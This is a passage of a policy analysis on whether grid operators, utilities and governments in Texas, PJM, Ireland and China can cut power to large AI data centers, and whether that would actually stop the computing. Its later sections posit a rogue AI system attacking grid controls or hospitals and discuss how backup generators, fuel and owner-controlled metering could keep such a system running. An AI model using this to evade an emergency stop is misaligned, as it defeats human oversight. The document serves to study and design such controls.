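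The companies called this double-counting. They argued that §39.169 lets the PUCT make up for the generation that a project takes away from the grid, and that the first data center's obligation already did that. They also said that shutting down within 30 minutes could damage servers and destroy computation results.

The PUCT sided with ERCOT, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose both data centers are running at full power and the wind farm is producing 100 MW:

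| Who curtails | Flow between the site and the grid |
|---|---|
| Neither | The site draws 425 MW |
| Load One only | The site draws 160 MW |
| Both | The site supplies 100 MW |

If only Load One curtails, Load Two uses all of the wind farm's output and none of it reaches other customers. ERCOT also warned that developers could otherwise pair a huge data center with a very small generator, so that ERCOT could not curtail most of the data center's demand. This warning somewhat overstates the problem, because utilities could still disconnect the rest of the site in firm load shed, but the order lets ERCOT act sooner, before homes lose power.

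The owner told the PUCT that a rapid shutdown could damage its servers. The PUCT required the site to be ready for one anyway, treating the possible damage as a business risk that the companies had accepted in return for a faster connection. This may be the order's most important point for an AI emergency stop. The PUCT softened the terms by asking ERCOT to give 60 minutes' notice when practicable.

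Construction Dive reports that the data center must be able to curtail its full load within 30 minutes, "with physical breaker disconnection if necessary." Its operator can volunteer for a 10-minute response but can't sell this flexibility, because the order bars the site from ERCOT's paid services and from utilities' load management programs. The conditions also bind later owners. The owners must ask the PUCT to review the conditions between three and five years after the order, which Construction Dive dates July 23 and White & Case dates July 24.

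The order also excludes these data centers from the calculation of two electric cooperatives' load-shed obligations. The data centers should already be off the grid by the time firm load shed begins, so a cooperative could not count on them for further cuts.

The 30-minute limit and the ban on payment apply only to sites whose PUCT orders include them. White & Case attributes both terms to the PUCT's general rule on co-location, §25.205, but the published rule contains neither. The PUCT could therefore set different terms for the next applicant, although three approvals with a 30-minute limit make a strong precedent.

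Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, wrote on LinkedIn after the decision that building beside a power plant in this way "now essentially requires full backup capacity". He later told Utility Dive that he meant enough backup to run the site off the grid for a meaningful period, and called this an untested assumption. If developers follow his reasoning, the strictest curtailment order in Texas will lead them to build data centers that can run longer without the grid.

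### Amazon and Comanche Peak

Talley suggests watching an application by Amazon and the power company Vistra for a campus next to Comanche Peak, a nuclear plant southwest of Fort Worth. Energy News Beat's *Amazon Wants Half of a Texas Nuclear Plant Behind the Meter* reports that ERCOT and the PUCT's staff recommend approval with a 30-minute emergency cutoff. The plant's two reactors can produce about 2,400 MW, so half would be roughly 1,200 MW.

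Opponents worry about losing so much steady power. In a corrected model, ERCOT's reserve margin, its spare capacity above expected peak demand, falls by less than one percentage point. Some local commenters still cite an earlier figure of 2.54 percent.

A cutoff would help the grid more here than at the wind farm. On a still evening, curtailing the Armstrong County data centers removes their demand but frees no wind power. Reactors run at nearly constant output, so ERCOT could count on recovering about 1,200 MW within half an hour on almost any day. If the PUCT adopts the recommendation, it will have applied the same time limit to wind, gas and nuclear power.

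### Slowing AI computing on request

The Texas arrangements let the owner decide how to reduce demand. A few companies have tried slowing the AI work itself.

Google has the most experience with curtailment contracts. It began by shifting tasks that could wait, such as processing YouTube videos, away from hours when a local grid was under strain. It then worked with Omaha Public Power District, a utility in Nebraska, to reduce the power its machine learning used during three grid events in 2024. In August 2025 it announced agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, its first to cover machine learning. By March 2026 it said its curtailment contracts with US utilities covered a total of 1,000 MW. Google carries out these reductions itself. It has cautioned that services such as Search and Maps, and cloud customers in essential industries, limit how flexible any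 one data center can be.

The 1,000 MW is a contracted capability, and Google has published little about how much it has actually reduced its power use, or for how long. Smaller trials are better documented. Emerald AI, a startup that sells software for reducing data centers' power use, ran one in Phoenix in May 2025 on 256 Nvidia chips in an Oracle data center. The local utility Salt River Project and EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, took part. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo et al., 2025) reports that the software cut the cluster's power use by 25 percent for three hours when demand was high, while keeping any slowdown of the AI jobs within agreed limits.

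Each job in the trial had a label for how much slowdown it could tolerate, from none to half speed. When the data center had to reduce the load on the grid, the software could lower a chip's power limit, give a job fewer chips or pause the job. Lowering the power limit often sacrifices the least work, because running a chip somewhat below its top speed cuts its power use by a larger percentage than its output.

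A second trial, in London in December 2025, used 96 newer Nvidia chips at a data center owned by the cloud company Nebius. Emerald AI ran it with National Grid, which operates the high-voltage network in England and Wales. Over five days, the cluster received more than 200 simulated grid instructions and reduced its power by up to 40 percent while its most important jobs kept running.

Both trials were tiny compared with Texas data centers. The Phoenix chips draw at most about 400 watts each, so all 256 use roughly 100 kilowatts, or perhaps twice that with the rest of their servers. A 300 MW campus draws more than a thousand times as much, and its biggest training jobs may occupy so many chips that few other jobs are left to slow down. The companies also had a stake in the outcome, because Emerald AI sells the software, and Nvidia has invested in Emerald and wants data centers connected faster.

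Even so, the basic result is believable because chips have had adjustable power limits for years, and pausing a job is routine. An AI data center can slow its computing soon after a request, hold the reduction for hours and then return to full speed, without the risk to servers that Crusoe described.

Software-based curtailment also depends entirely on the customer, who installs the software, decides which jobs are flexible and can switch the software off. The utility's meter can show that demand fell from 300 MW to 225 MW, but not which jobs slowed down. If the customer labeled one AI system's work as urgent, that system could run at full speed throughout the reduction while other jobs slowed.

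## Do grid operators outside Texas have the same power?

Grid operators outside Texas can also order utilities to cut customers off when the grid is about to fail, but deciding that large data centers should be cut off first is a separate power. PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator, asked for something close to that power in August 2026, and federal regulators rejected most of the plan two months later. They objected mainly that PJM was trying to choose among retail customers, which is a job for the states.

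### The general power to shed load

NERC's mandatory standards require grid operators and utilities across the continental United States to plan for manual load shedding. Drawing on lessons from the February 2021 storm, the standards also require utilities to identify critical natural gas facilities and give them priority, but they don't place data centers first or last in the order of disconnection. During that storm, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across much of the Great Plains, ordered load shedding for the first time. European Union law likewise requires national grid operators to have a procedure for disconnecting demand manually.

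A utility in Ohio or Virginia can therefore cut off a data center during an ordinary load-shed order if its control room can open the right breakers and its plan includes the site. Senate Bill 6 requires Texas utilities to prepare for this, but only in the ERCOT region. Amarillo, Beaumont and El Paso are on other grids, so the curtailment clause does not cover data centers there.

### PJM's plan to cut new data centers first

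PJM serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. Its territory includes Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. In July 2026, PJM's auction for future generating capacity hit its price cap and still fell about 6,800 MW short of what PJM needed for reliability, according to *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* in Tom's Hardware.

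PJM's independent market monitor had already proposed a stricter solution. It filed a complaint asking FERC to rule that PJM could add large data centers only when it could serve them reliably. FERC denied the complaint as procedurally inadequate but acknowledged that it raised "very important issues", according to *FERC Denies PJM LL Complaint* (2026), a note from the New York State Reliability Council (NYSRC).

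PJM's own plan, filed on August 13 and called Interim Resource Adequacy Service, would have let the data centers connect but curtailed them when supply ran short. It covered new customers with a peak demand of at least 50 MW. PJM would have counted connection points within a one-mile radius as one site, according to Mondaq's *PJM Board Directs FERC Filing On Reliability Backstop Procurement*. This would have stopped developers from avoiding the threshold by splitting a campus into several 40 MW connections.

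PJM's plan would have treated a site like any other customer if it had secured enough generating capacity for its whole demand by June 1, 2027. Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* reports that, for other sites, only the uncovered part of the demand could have been reduced. A 300 MW data center that had secured 200 MW of capacity could have lost 100 MW in a shortage and kept the other 200 MW. The plan was therefore poorly suited to shutting down a whole site.

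PJM pays some customers to cut their demand before an emergency begins, and it would have called on the new data centers to reduce theirs before it used those paid programs. In Texas, ERCOT has to use up most of its paid services before it can invoke Senate Bill 6's backup clause. PJM's filing also capped the amount of the service for each year and each local area, and excluded areas where utilities arrange their own capacity instead of buying it through PJM's auction (PJM, 2026).

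Under PJM's plan, customers would have received compensation for each reduction, unless they waived it, at half the penalty rate that applies to PJM's paid demand-response programs in a full emergency. Sites with backup generators could probably have kept their computers running by switching to them, because the new procedure would have called for utilities to "reduce or transfer" the demand, according to the American Public Power Association.

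PJM told Reuters that it had no authority to curtail individual sites and would need utilities and state governments to do it, Tom's Hardware reports. ERCOT also depends on utilities for this.

### Why FERC said no

On October 9, 2026, FERC approved a registry of large loads but rejected the curtailment service and the related rules on bringing new capacity. T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'* quotes the commission's reasons. Several provisions appeared to place obligations directly on new large loads, most of which are retail customers. Others appeared to "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed". The payments, which PJM had included to make the plan fairer, appeared to set a retail rate.

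These objections follow from how the Federal Power Act divides authority over electricity. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, while states regulate retail sales to final customers. PJM is regulated by FERC. A household and a data center in Virginia are both retail customers, so a rule that disconnects one before the other looks like a decision about retail service.

FERC also thought the plan might discriminate against large loads. According to Kearney's Reuters report, *Une commission américaine approuve le registre des centres de données*, PJM can file a revised version but would have to explain, among other things, why data centers should lose grid power before other big electricity users. The 50 MW threshold in the August plan applied to new customers of any kind, so PJM would have treated a new steel mill of that size the same way as a data center. PJM can also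 argue that these customers create the demand it has not yet found supply for. That argument doesn't explain why a new 45 MW site should be spared, since such a site adds to the shortage too.

Texas largely avoids the jurisdictional problem because ERCOT's grid is mostly isolated from the rest of the country and FERC does not regulate its rates. The Texas legislature can write rules for the grid operator, utilities and retail customers in a single act. When ERCOT adopted its ride-through rule, industrial customers argued that it lacked authority over them, but the dispute was over what a single state had delegated to ERCOT. Speaking about connection rules in June, Texas energy consultant Arushi Sharma Frank told Utility Dive that ERCOT was "lucky" to have a regulator that directly governs such solutions.

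David Rosner, a FERC commissioner, agreed with PJM that data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers in an emergency, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. But he wanted state regulators to write "clear rules for which customers should be curtailed first", and PJM to use them only after it had exhausted voluntary reductions, which is roughly the order Texas uses.

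PJM can still order utilities to shed load, and a utility can still meet its share by disconnecting a data center if its state allows it. FERC objected to PJM choosing which customers to disconnect. Unless a revised plan succeeds, 13 states and the District of Columbia would need to adopt matching rules for the region to have a uniform order of disconnection. Virginia's decision would matter most because it has so many data centers.

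### The registry

PJM could begin building its registry on October 12. Kearney reports that the registry can record each site's location, power suppliers, opening date, planned growth in demand, backup generation and backup fuel. PJM's *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026), a July summary of the plan, proposed giving states, utilities and federal regulators access to the registry, with safeguards for confidential data. PJM argued that they would need the data to set priorities for cutting power to retail customers.

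The registry can't be used to cut power, but it would save time in an emergency. A state official who wanted to disconnect a particular data center would need to know which utility serves it and how much backup generation it has, and the registry should include both. Judging by the published descriptions, it does not record which companies' AI systems run in each data center, and a large one may have many tenants.

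### Curtailment that customers choose

FERC has been much more willing to accept curtailment when the customer agrees to it in return for a connection. In December 2025 it found PJM's rules for data centers beside power plants inadequate, and it largely upheld that decision on June 18, 2026, in its *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026). National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) lists three new transmission services that PJM must offer to customers who can limit what they draw from the grid:

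| Service | What the customer accepts |
|---|---|
| Interim non-firm service | Interruptions until the grid can provide firm service |
| Firm contract demand | A fixed ceiling on its draw from the grid |
| Non-firm contract demand | Interruptions whenever the grid lacks room |

Firm contract demand resembles the cap on net draw in Texas's Batch Zero. A site with such a cap has bought less service, and no regulator has ranked it against other customers.

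On the same day, FERC ordered PJM and five other grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or propose better ones. One concern was that the rules lacked flexible service for large loads willing to limit their use of the transmission system, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection To Revise Tariff To Expedite Data Center Development*. FERC claimed exclusive authority over how operators study transmission service for these customers, but declined to decide whether it had jurisdiction over the rest of the connection process. It left retail service to the states, so the October ruling was consistent with what FERC had said in June.

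FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the June order to PJM, discusses SPP's earlier proposals for "high impact large loads." One of them, Conditional High Impact Large Load Service, lets a site connect sooner if it accepts that SPP may curtail it. Like the Texas option for sites on congested lines, it lets the operator curtail customers who signed up for it.

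The six operators filed their answers in November. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) finds that the operators use similar tools, including size thresholds and flexible service, but differ on curtailment and whether a project must bring its own power. PJM proposed to offer the three services from March 16, 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. FERC had not ruled on the filings at the start of December.

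Like ERCOT, PJM wants ride-through rules for large computing sites. It filed them in November, citing an incident in its region on July 22, 2026. NERC issued an alert about computational loads in 2026. Through an alert, NERC can urge grid operators and utilities to act and require them to report what they have done, but an alert is not an enforceable standard and gives nobody a new right to disconnect a data center.

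### Other states

State laws on data centers have often focused on who pays. Oregon's POWER Act of 2025 required the state's utility regulator to create a separate class for customers that can use more than 20 MW and to make them pay the costs they cause. Virginia has ordered data center operators to pay for their own dedicated grid infrastructure, Tom's Hardware reports. Neither measure specifies where data centers rank in the order of disconnection.

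Rosner's appeal in October suggests that he did not think the states in PJM had set clear enough priorities. FERC's ruling also gives those states a practical reason to act, because PJM can't act for them. A state could copy the curtailment clause of Senate Bill 6 almost word for word, since it works through the utility and the conditions for connecting a site, but the part where the state also instructs the grid operator would be harder to copy because PJM answers to FERC.

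### Ireland and China

Data centers used 22 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, a far larger share than in most countries. In November 2021 the Irish energy regulator, the CRU, told the grid companies to consider several factors when a data center applied to connect, including whether the site was in a constrained part of the grid, whether it could bring generation or storage to match its demand, and whether it could reduce its consumption on request when the system was under strain. The CRU's December 2025 policy requires new data centers to provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the demand they request.

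Data centers that bring their own power supply help a grid that is short of power, but disconnection becomes a less certain way to stop them. A site with a power plant large enough to meet its demand may be able to run without the grid for as long as its fuel lasts. PJM's rejected plan also encouraged developers to secure new supply, but that supply could have been far away, in which case it could not have powered a site disconnected from the grid.

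China gives public officials a much more direct role. Under national rules revised in 2023, local governments draw up plans for "orderly power use" that list which companies must reduce their use in a shortage, and by how much. Grid companies carry out the plans and have built load management systems that monitor large customers and can switch off some of their circuits remotely. In August 2022, when drought reduced hydropower in Sichuan, the province ordered industrial users across most of its territory to stop production for six days, and later extended the order.

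In the Sichuan order, the government chose a class of customers and stopped their work for days while sparing households. PJM could not get permission to do this even for new data centers. A Chinese data center might not be near the top of the list of customers to cut off, however, because local officials write the plans and could either rank it as an energy-intensive factory or protect it as essential infrastructure.

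### How much AI computing do such powers cover?

| Place or service | Who can select a large data center | Trigger | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (ERCOT) | The utility in firm load shed; ERCOT for some sites with backup generation or a power plant next door | A power shortage or local grid emergency | "Any necessary equipment" at transmission-voltage sites connected after 2025 |
| PJM | The utility, subject to state rules | A load-shed order from PJM | The new registry requires information, not switchgear |
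| Flexible service in PJM (pending) and SPP | The grid operator, within the terms the customer accepted | Too little room on the grid | The customer must be able to limit its draw |
| Ireland | The grid operator | Strain on the system | Generation or storage to match a new site's demand |
| China | Local government, through the grid company | A power shortage | Monitoring and control systems for large customers |

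Nobody publishes a count of the AI chips under each set of rules, so electricity use has to serve as a proxy. The approved large loads in Texas had July 2026 peaks totaling 4,370 MW. If they ran at those peaks all year, they would use about 38 terawatt-hours, or about 9 percent of the roughly 415 terawatt-hours that the International Energy Agency estimated all the world's data centers used in 2024.

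The true share of data center electricity is probably lower, because the Texas figure includes cryptocurrency mines and other industry, few sites run at their peak all year, and the world's data centers use more power now than in 2024. Texas may have a larger share of AI computing than of data center electricity, because many of its new campuses are for AI. But the curtailment clause of Senate Bill 6 covers only load connected since the start of 2026, which is probably a small part of the 4,370 MW.

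PJM has more data center demand to disconnect than Texas does. Kearney reports that PJM expects this demand to triple to about 29,000 MW by 2030, which implies nearly 10,000 MW today, more than twice the Texas total. FERC's ruling therefore left the larger group of data centers without a region-wide order of disconnection. The balance could shift if Texas builds much of its connection queue, because the clause will cover every new, non-exempt site on the high-voltage network there.

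## Does a data center stop computing when it is cut off from the grid?

A large data center usually keeps computing for at least the first day after it is cut off from the grid, because batteries take over at once and diesel generators start within about a minute. But some AI training sites have no such backup for their chips, which would stop almost immediately. Other AI sites generate their own electricity all the time, so cutting them off might not affect their computing at all.

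### The first minutes

A server's internal power supply can keep it running for only a few hundredths of a second without outside power. Data centers therefore put an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) between the grid and the servers. It usually consists of batteries and electronics that switch the servers to battery power when the grid voltage leaves its normal range. NERC's *Incident Review* describes central units of 2 to 5 MW and units of 3 to 4 kW in individual server racks. Some sites instead use a heavy flywheel to keep a generator turning while a diesel engine starts.

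The batteries only have to last until the generators take over. According to 7x24 Exchange, an association for people who run data centers, most sites wait a few seconds in case grid power returns, and their generators typically carry the load in under 30 seconds. Sites with many generators may need up to a minute. Decades ago, some designs had batteries for 15 minutes or more, but Data Center Dynamics' *The race to reduce UPS runtime* reports that many new designs are meant to switch to generator power in three minutes or less.

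This leaves little time to fix a generator that doesn't start properly. ABB, an electrical equipment maker, describes a 2012 storm that cut power to an Amazon Web Services data center. Servers began losing power after about seven minutes, when the UPS ran down, and the generators took another ten minutes to stabilize. Service was out for 20 minutes in all. The generators then powered the data center for more than 30 hours.

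### Fuel for hours or days

The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers for reliability, requires at least 12 hours of on-site fuel for the generators that carry the design load, according to the trade magazine Mission Critical. Many owners store enough for a day or two and have contracts for further deliveries. Hospitals don't necessarily store more. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, explains in *Emergency Generator* that a hospital must plan for 96 hours without outside support but doesn't have to keep 96 hours of fuel.

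With fuel deliveries, a data center can run for much longer than its tanks would last, and generator breakdowns then become the main risk. NREL, a US national laboratory, found that a single well-maintained diesel generator cannot guarantee power through an outage of several days. A large data center has dozens of generators, usually including spares, so one breakdown may not stop any computers.

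The price of fuel is unlikely to stop them either. Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026) reports that conflicts in the Middle East raised US diesel prices by up to 40 percent. An increase that large would raise the fuel cost in the earlier example to about $390 per megawatt-hour, still far below the $1,800 in rent from the chips.

Virginia Conservation Network (2026), which campaigns for stricter limits on generators, says Virginia has approved nearly 13,000 diesel generators for data centers. At 2 MW each, a common size, they could produce about 26,000 MW, more than twice what all the data centers in PJM's region now use. However, the approvals probably include spares and generators for sites that haven't been built yet.

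### Northern Virginia, July 2024

The best-documented case of data centers leaving the grid together was an accident. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia and caused a permanent short circuit. Breakers disconnected the line, then automatically reclosed several times, as they normally do, to test whether the fault had cleared. Each attempt caused another dip in voltage. NERC counted six faults in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds.

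About 1,500 MW of data center demand left the grid when the data centers' own equipment, not the utility, switched it to backup. Many sites had controls that counted voltage dips and moved the site to backup after three dips within a minute. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW dropped off. Grid voltage soon returned to normal, but that demand stayed off for hours because these controls keep a site on backup until its staff reconnect it manually.

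NERC does not say how many sites were involved. Microgrid Knowledge's *Data Center Executives Say Islanding Important* says there were 60, citing a report by the consultancy Capgemini, but places the event in summer 2025. If 60 is correct, the sites dropped an average of 25 MW each.

The owners told NERC that they had transferred their load to backup power, which is what the controls are meant to do. NERC didn't measure computing, so its review doesn't prove that every server stayed on. But NERC reported no computer shutdowns, and an outage across 1,500 MW of data centers would have been hard to miss. Most likely, almost all the computing continued for hours while the grid supplied none of its power.

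A larger transfer followed on July 22, 2026. PJM reports that a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service, and data centers drawing 2,970 MW began switching to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to switch. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 MW, less than the sum of the two waves, perhaps because some sites had already returned. Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* puts the loss lower, at roughly 3,000 MW. A loss of 3,800 MW would have exceeded ERCOT's limit of 3,200 MW, but PJM belongs to a much larger grid, and its operators restored the balance within nine minutes.

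NERC expects to write ride-through standards for large computing sites in 2027. These could make accidental transfers to backup power rarer, but the sites would still have batteries and generators to keep servers running when a utility deliberately disconnects them.

### Why some AI training sites have less backup

A company training an AI model can often tolerate its computers stopping without warning, which a bank or a hospital can't easily do. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and its training progress. After a power failure, the company reloads the last checkpoint and resumes training. If the software saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a sudden stop destroys 15 minutes of work on average. Companies that serve AI models to customers have more to lose, because their product stops working during an outage.

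*Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026) says that an AI data center doesn't need a UPS if it uses checkpoints, although the paper still lists backup power as a normal feature of these sites. At a site with generators but no UPS, the chips would stop when the breakers opened, but the training run could resume once the generators were running.

Microsoft's Fairwater AI campus near Atlanta has no on-site generation or uninterruptible power supplies for its AI chips. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the site's grid supply is reliable enough to do without them. Microsoft expects the grid to be available 99.99 percent of the time, which allows for about 53 minutes of outages a year. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts the power of the site's computing equipment at 321 MW. If the local utility opened every breaker feeding the campus, the AI chips would almost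 certainly stop. The campus has some energy storage, but Microsoft says it is there to smooth rapid swings in demand.

Fairwater shows that a company will build a very large AI site without backup power for the chips, but it is only one campus. Microsoft's statement covers only the chips, so cooling, networking and data storage may well have their own backup power. Microsoft also links the campus to its other data centers so that it can move work between them.

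### Data centers that make their own power

Many AI developers are installing gas turbines, engines or fuel cells because a grid connection can take years. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) calls a site "grid-parallel" if the grid and local generators can both supply the computers. An "off-grid" site has no working grid connection, so a utility has nothing to disconnect.

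Two of their examples, both 1,000 MW data centers, show how much the mix of on-site generation and grid power matters. The first generates 250 MW itself and imports 750 MW. If the utility cuts it off, about three quarters of the load has to stop. The second has 1,200 MW of generation and can import at most 250 MW. It can keep running at full power without the grid, provided its generators can hold a steady frequency on their own.

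Estimates of how many sites will do this vary with what each analyst counts:

- Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*, found 59 US data centers planning about 90 GW of on-site power, more than a quarter of all planned US data center capacity. About 2 GW was operating in mid-2026, at four projects.
- BloombergNEF counted 115 projects worldwide that plan about 114 GW of on-site gas power, almost 90 percent of them in the US, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026).
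- The research firm Occam Edge counted only 12 projects, with 10.6 GW of announced capacity, where on-site generation is the primary supply. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports this figure.

Most of this capacity may never be built, since 60 percent of what Thomas found exists only as announcements or early plans. Holbrook and colleagues are more optimistic because they count 75 GW of binding equipment orders for AI sites. But buying a turbine doesn't secure a permit or a gas pipeline, and New Mexico has already rejected a pipeline for one of the largest projects. Thomas and Holbrook's team agree more closely about the near future, and both expect about 3 GW to be in operation by the end of 2026.

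Counts of sites with no grid connection are harder to find, but Thomas names several. The Monarch campus in West Virginia and the Joule campus in Utah plan to operate entirely off the grid. Meta plans to run its El Paso data center on 366 MW of gas generators for the first five years, after which it may connect to the grid. According to Holbrook and colleagues, OpenAI was about to start operations in September 2026 at an off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 GW of computing capacity.

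The known details of five AI and data center campuses suggest very different results from the same action by a utility:

| Campus | Power for the computers | Likely effect of cutting grid supply |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater, near Atlanta | Grid, with no generators or UPS for the AI chips | The chips stop |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | Grid and on-site turbines, 360 MW of them built by January 2026 | Part of the campus could continue |
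| xAI Colossus 1, Memphis | Grid, with turbines and batteries on site | Much of the campus could continue |
| Vantage, Sterling, Virginia | On-site turbines | None |
| OpenAI, Shackelford County, Texas | On-site gas engines | None |

The Abilene and Memphis entries depend on equipment whose settings are not public. Some generators shut down when they are disconnected from the grid, and restarting them without outside power requires additional equipment.

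On-site power can also fail. Equipment problems have reportedly taken the Abilene campus offline for days at a time (Axios). In July 2026 an off-grid data center in Virginia, probably Vantage's, lost power from its turbines for 24 hours but kept running on diesel generators. So a site with no grid connection can still have backup power.

The two data centers beside the wind farm in Armstrong County, Texas, must curtail when ERCOT instructs them. Google is also deploying 930 MW of off-grid turbines at a campus in the county, according to Holbrook and colleagues. Opening the breakers at the wind-farm sites wouldn't stop computers that run on those turbines.

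### Why Texas accepts this outcome

Grid operators care only about how much power a site draws from the grid, so the backup clause in Texas's Senate Bill 6 and the Public Utility Commission of Texas's approvals for data centers beside power plants both allow a site to switch to generators. Federal emergency orders have also called for the use of backup generators to help the grid.

The law's paid service for large loads requires sites to "remain curtailed" until the alert ends or they can safely return. But the Texas Legislature didn't define curtailment as a reduction in computing. After firm load shed, the utility's meter at the grid connection reads zero whether the servers are off or running at full speed on diesel generators.

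Thomas calls Senate Bill 6 a "kill switch" law and suggests it may have sped up the building of on-site power generation in Texas. The evidence for that effect is weak, since long waits to connect to the grid and cheap local gas already gave developers strong reasons to build their own power plants.

### What a 200 MW site could keep running

Suppose a data center uses 200 MW, of which the computers draw 160 MW and the cooling and other equipment 40 MW. It has 120 MW of diesel generators and 200,000 gallons of fuel. At 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, the fuel can produce:

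200,000 ÷ 70 = about 2,860 MWh

At full output, that lasts about 24 hours.

When the utility opens the breakers, the batteries briefly power the site. It has to cut its demand by 80 MW before the batteries run down, or the generators will overload and shut off. An owner can arrange this in advance by connecting the generators to only some of the computer halls. If cooling falls in proportion to computing, the remaining 120 MW supports 96 MW of computers, or 60 percent of the total. At the earlier example's 600 AI chips per megawatt, including cooling, 72,000 of the site's 120,000 chips keep running.

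The owner could also run fewer chips for longer:

| Generator output | Power for computers | Chips running | Time without a fuel delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 MW | 96 MW | 72,000 | 24 hours |
| 60 MW | 48 MW | 36,000 | 48 hours |
| 20 MW | 16 MW | 12,000 | 6 days |

Running all 120 MW burns 8,400 gallons of fuel an hour, roughly one tanker truck's load, which would be hard to sustain for weeks. But 20 MW needs only about four trucks a day, so an owner who wanted to keep one AI system running could do so for a long time by shutting down everything else.

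Suppose the same site has only 40 MW of generators, connected to the cooling and controls. The computers stop when the breakers open, or a few minutes later if they have batteries. The building then needs much less cooling. If the remaining equipment draws 5 MW, the same fuel lasts almost 24 days. The owner could still run some servers by rewiring the site so that the generators also fed them. The generators could then support 32 MW of computers for about three days.

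Senate Bill 6's backup clause covers customers whose generators can serve at least half their demand. It would therefore apply to the first site, whose generators can serve 60 percent, but not to the second, whose generators can serve only 20 percent. This would give ERCOT extra authority only over the site that can keep most of its chips running. It would have to rely on firm load shed or another arrangement at the site whose chips would stop.

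### What would make the computers stop

Losing grid supply stops the computing only if something also keeps the generators from powering the servers. The simplest method is a control that opens the generator breakers feeding the computer halls and prevents anyone from closing them. The batteries would then run down within minutes. Cooling and control systems could stay on their own generators, as at the second site above, to keep the chips from overheating.

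The control could also disconnect the batteries, but how hard that would be depends on the design. 160 MW of computers would have 32 to 80 central UPS units of the sizes NERC describes, or 40,000 to 53,000 small ones in the server racks. Waiting a few minutes for the rack batteries to run down would be much easier than disconnecting them. Many computer rooms already have an emergency power-off switch, mainly to protect firefighters, that disconnects the UPS along with the other supplies.

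A control that shut the computers down whenever the site lost grid power would also do so in ordinary blackouts. Microsoft evidently accepts that for the chips at Fairwater, but a company serving customers probably wouldn't. A separate stop command would avoid the problem. The site could still run on its generators when a storm cut grid power, and would lose them only if someone with the authority to stop the computers sent the command.

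At a site with its own power plant, the command would also have to shut down the turbines or engines. Closing the gas pipeline might do this within minutes, because such sites usually store little gas. But some have diesel backup, and Holbrook and colleagues also describe suppliers that deliver compressed gas by truck, so closing the pipeline might not be enough.

Whoever gave the order would also need a way to check that it had worked. The utility's meter would show the same reading whether the data center had stopped computing or was running on diesel, so the site would need meters on the circuits that feed the servers, with readings that its owner couldn't alter.

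## Who could lawfully order a disconnection because of an AI emergency?

ERCOT and the utilities could lawfully cut power to a Texas data center if the AI system inside it were damaging the grid. If the system were causing harm elsewhere while the grid was operating normally, no grid law would clearly allow them to disconnect it. The Texas governor's disaster powers or a court order might provide the authority, but there is no obvious precedent for using either this way.

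Suppose a 300 MW data center in Texas runs one powerful AI system. In one emergency, the "grid attack", the system breaks into utilities' control computers and starts opening breakers. In the other, the "hospital attack", it disables computers at hospitals in Texas and several other states, while ERCOT has ample reserves and the frequency stays at 60 Hz. No court is known to have ruled on anything similar, so the answers in this table are readings of the legal texts:

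| Who might order the site cut off | Grid attack | Hospital attack |
|---|---|---|
| The data center's owner | Yes | Yes |
| ERCOT | Yes | No |
| The utility | Yes | Doubtful |
| The Texas governor | Probably, after declaring a disaster | Possibly, after declaring a disaster |
| The US energy secretary | Probably, if the president identifies a grid security emergency | No |
| A court | Possibly | Possibly |

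### ERCOT and the utilities

The power to shed load depends on an electrical emergency. The curtailment clause in Texas Senate Bill 6 applies "during firm load shed". Section 38.076 of the Utilities Code, as FindLaw reproduces it, governs how utilities share the cuts that ERCOT orders "during an energy emergency". In the hospital attack there is no shortage or overloaded line, so ERCOT has no reason to shed load.

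In the grid attack, ERCOT might not have to wait for a shortage. The PUCT's rule §25.200, *Load Shedding, Curtailments, and Redispatch* (2001), lets ERCOT interrupt transmission service "for the purpose of maintaining ERCOT system stability and safety." If ERCOT had good evidence that an AI system in the data center was opening breakers, cutting off the site would fit that purpose. ERCOT only has to show that it was trying to protect the grid, though the owner might object that the system could continue the attack on backup power.

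The rule also requires load shedding to be "non-discriminatory", and the December 2024 text of *Load Shedding, Curtailments, and Redispatch* keeps that wording. This most likely means that a utility needs a good reason, related to the grid or public safety, for treating similar customers differently. It can't require identical treatment for every customer, because utilities already try to spare critical loads. The grid attack would be a good reason to disconnect an AI data center first. A utility that singled one out during an ordinary shortage because it distrusted the AI would have a weaker defense, although it could argue that the disconnection kept the power on in homes.

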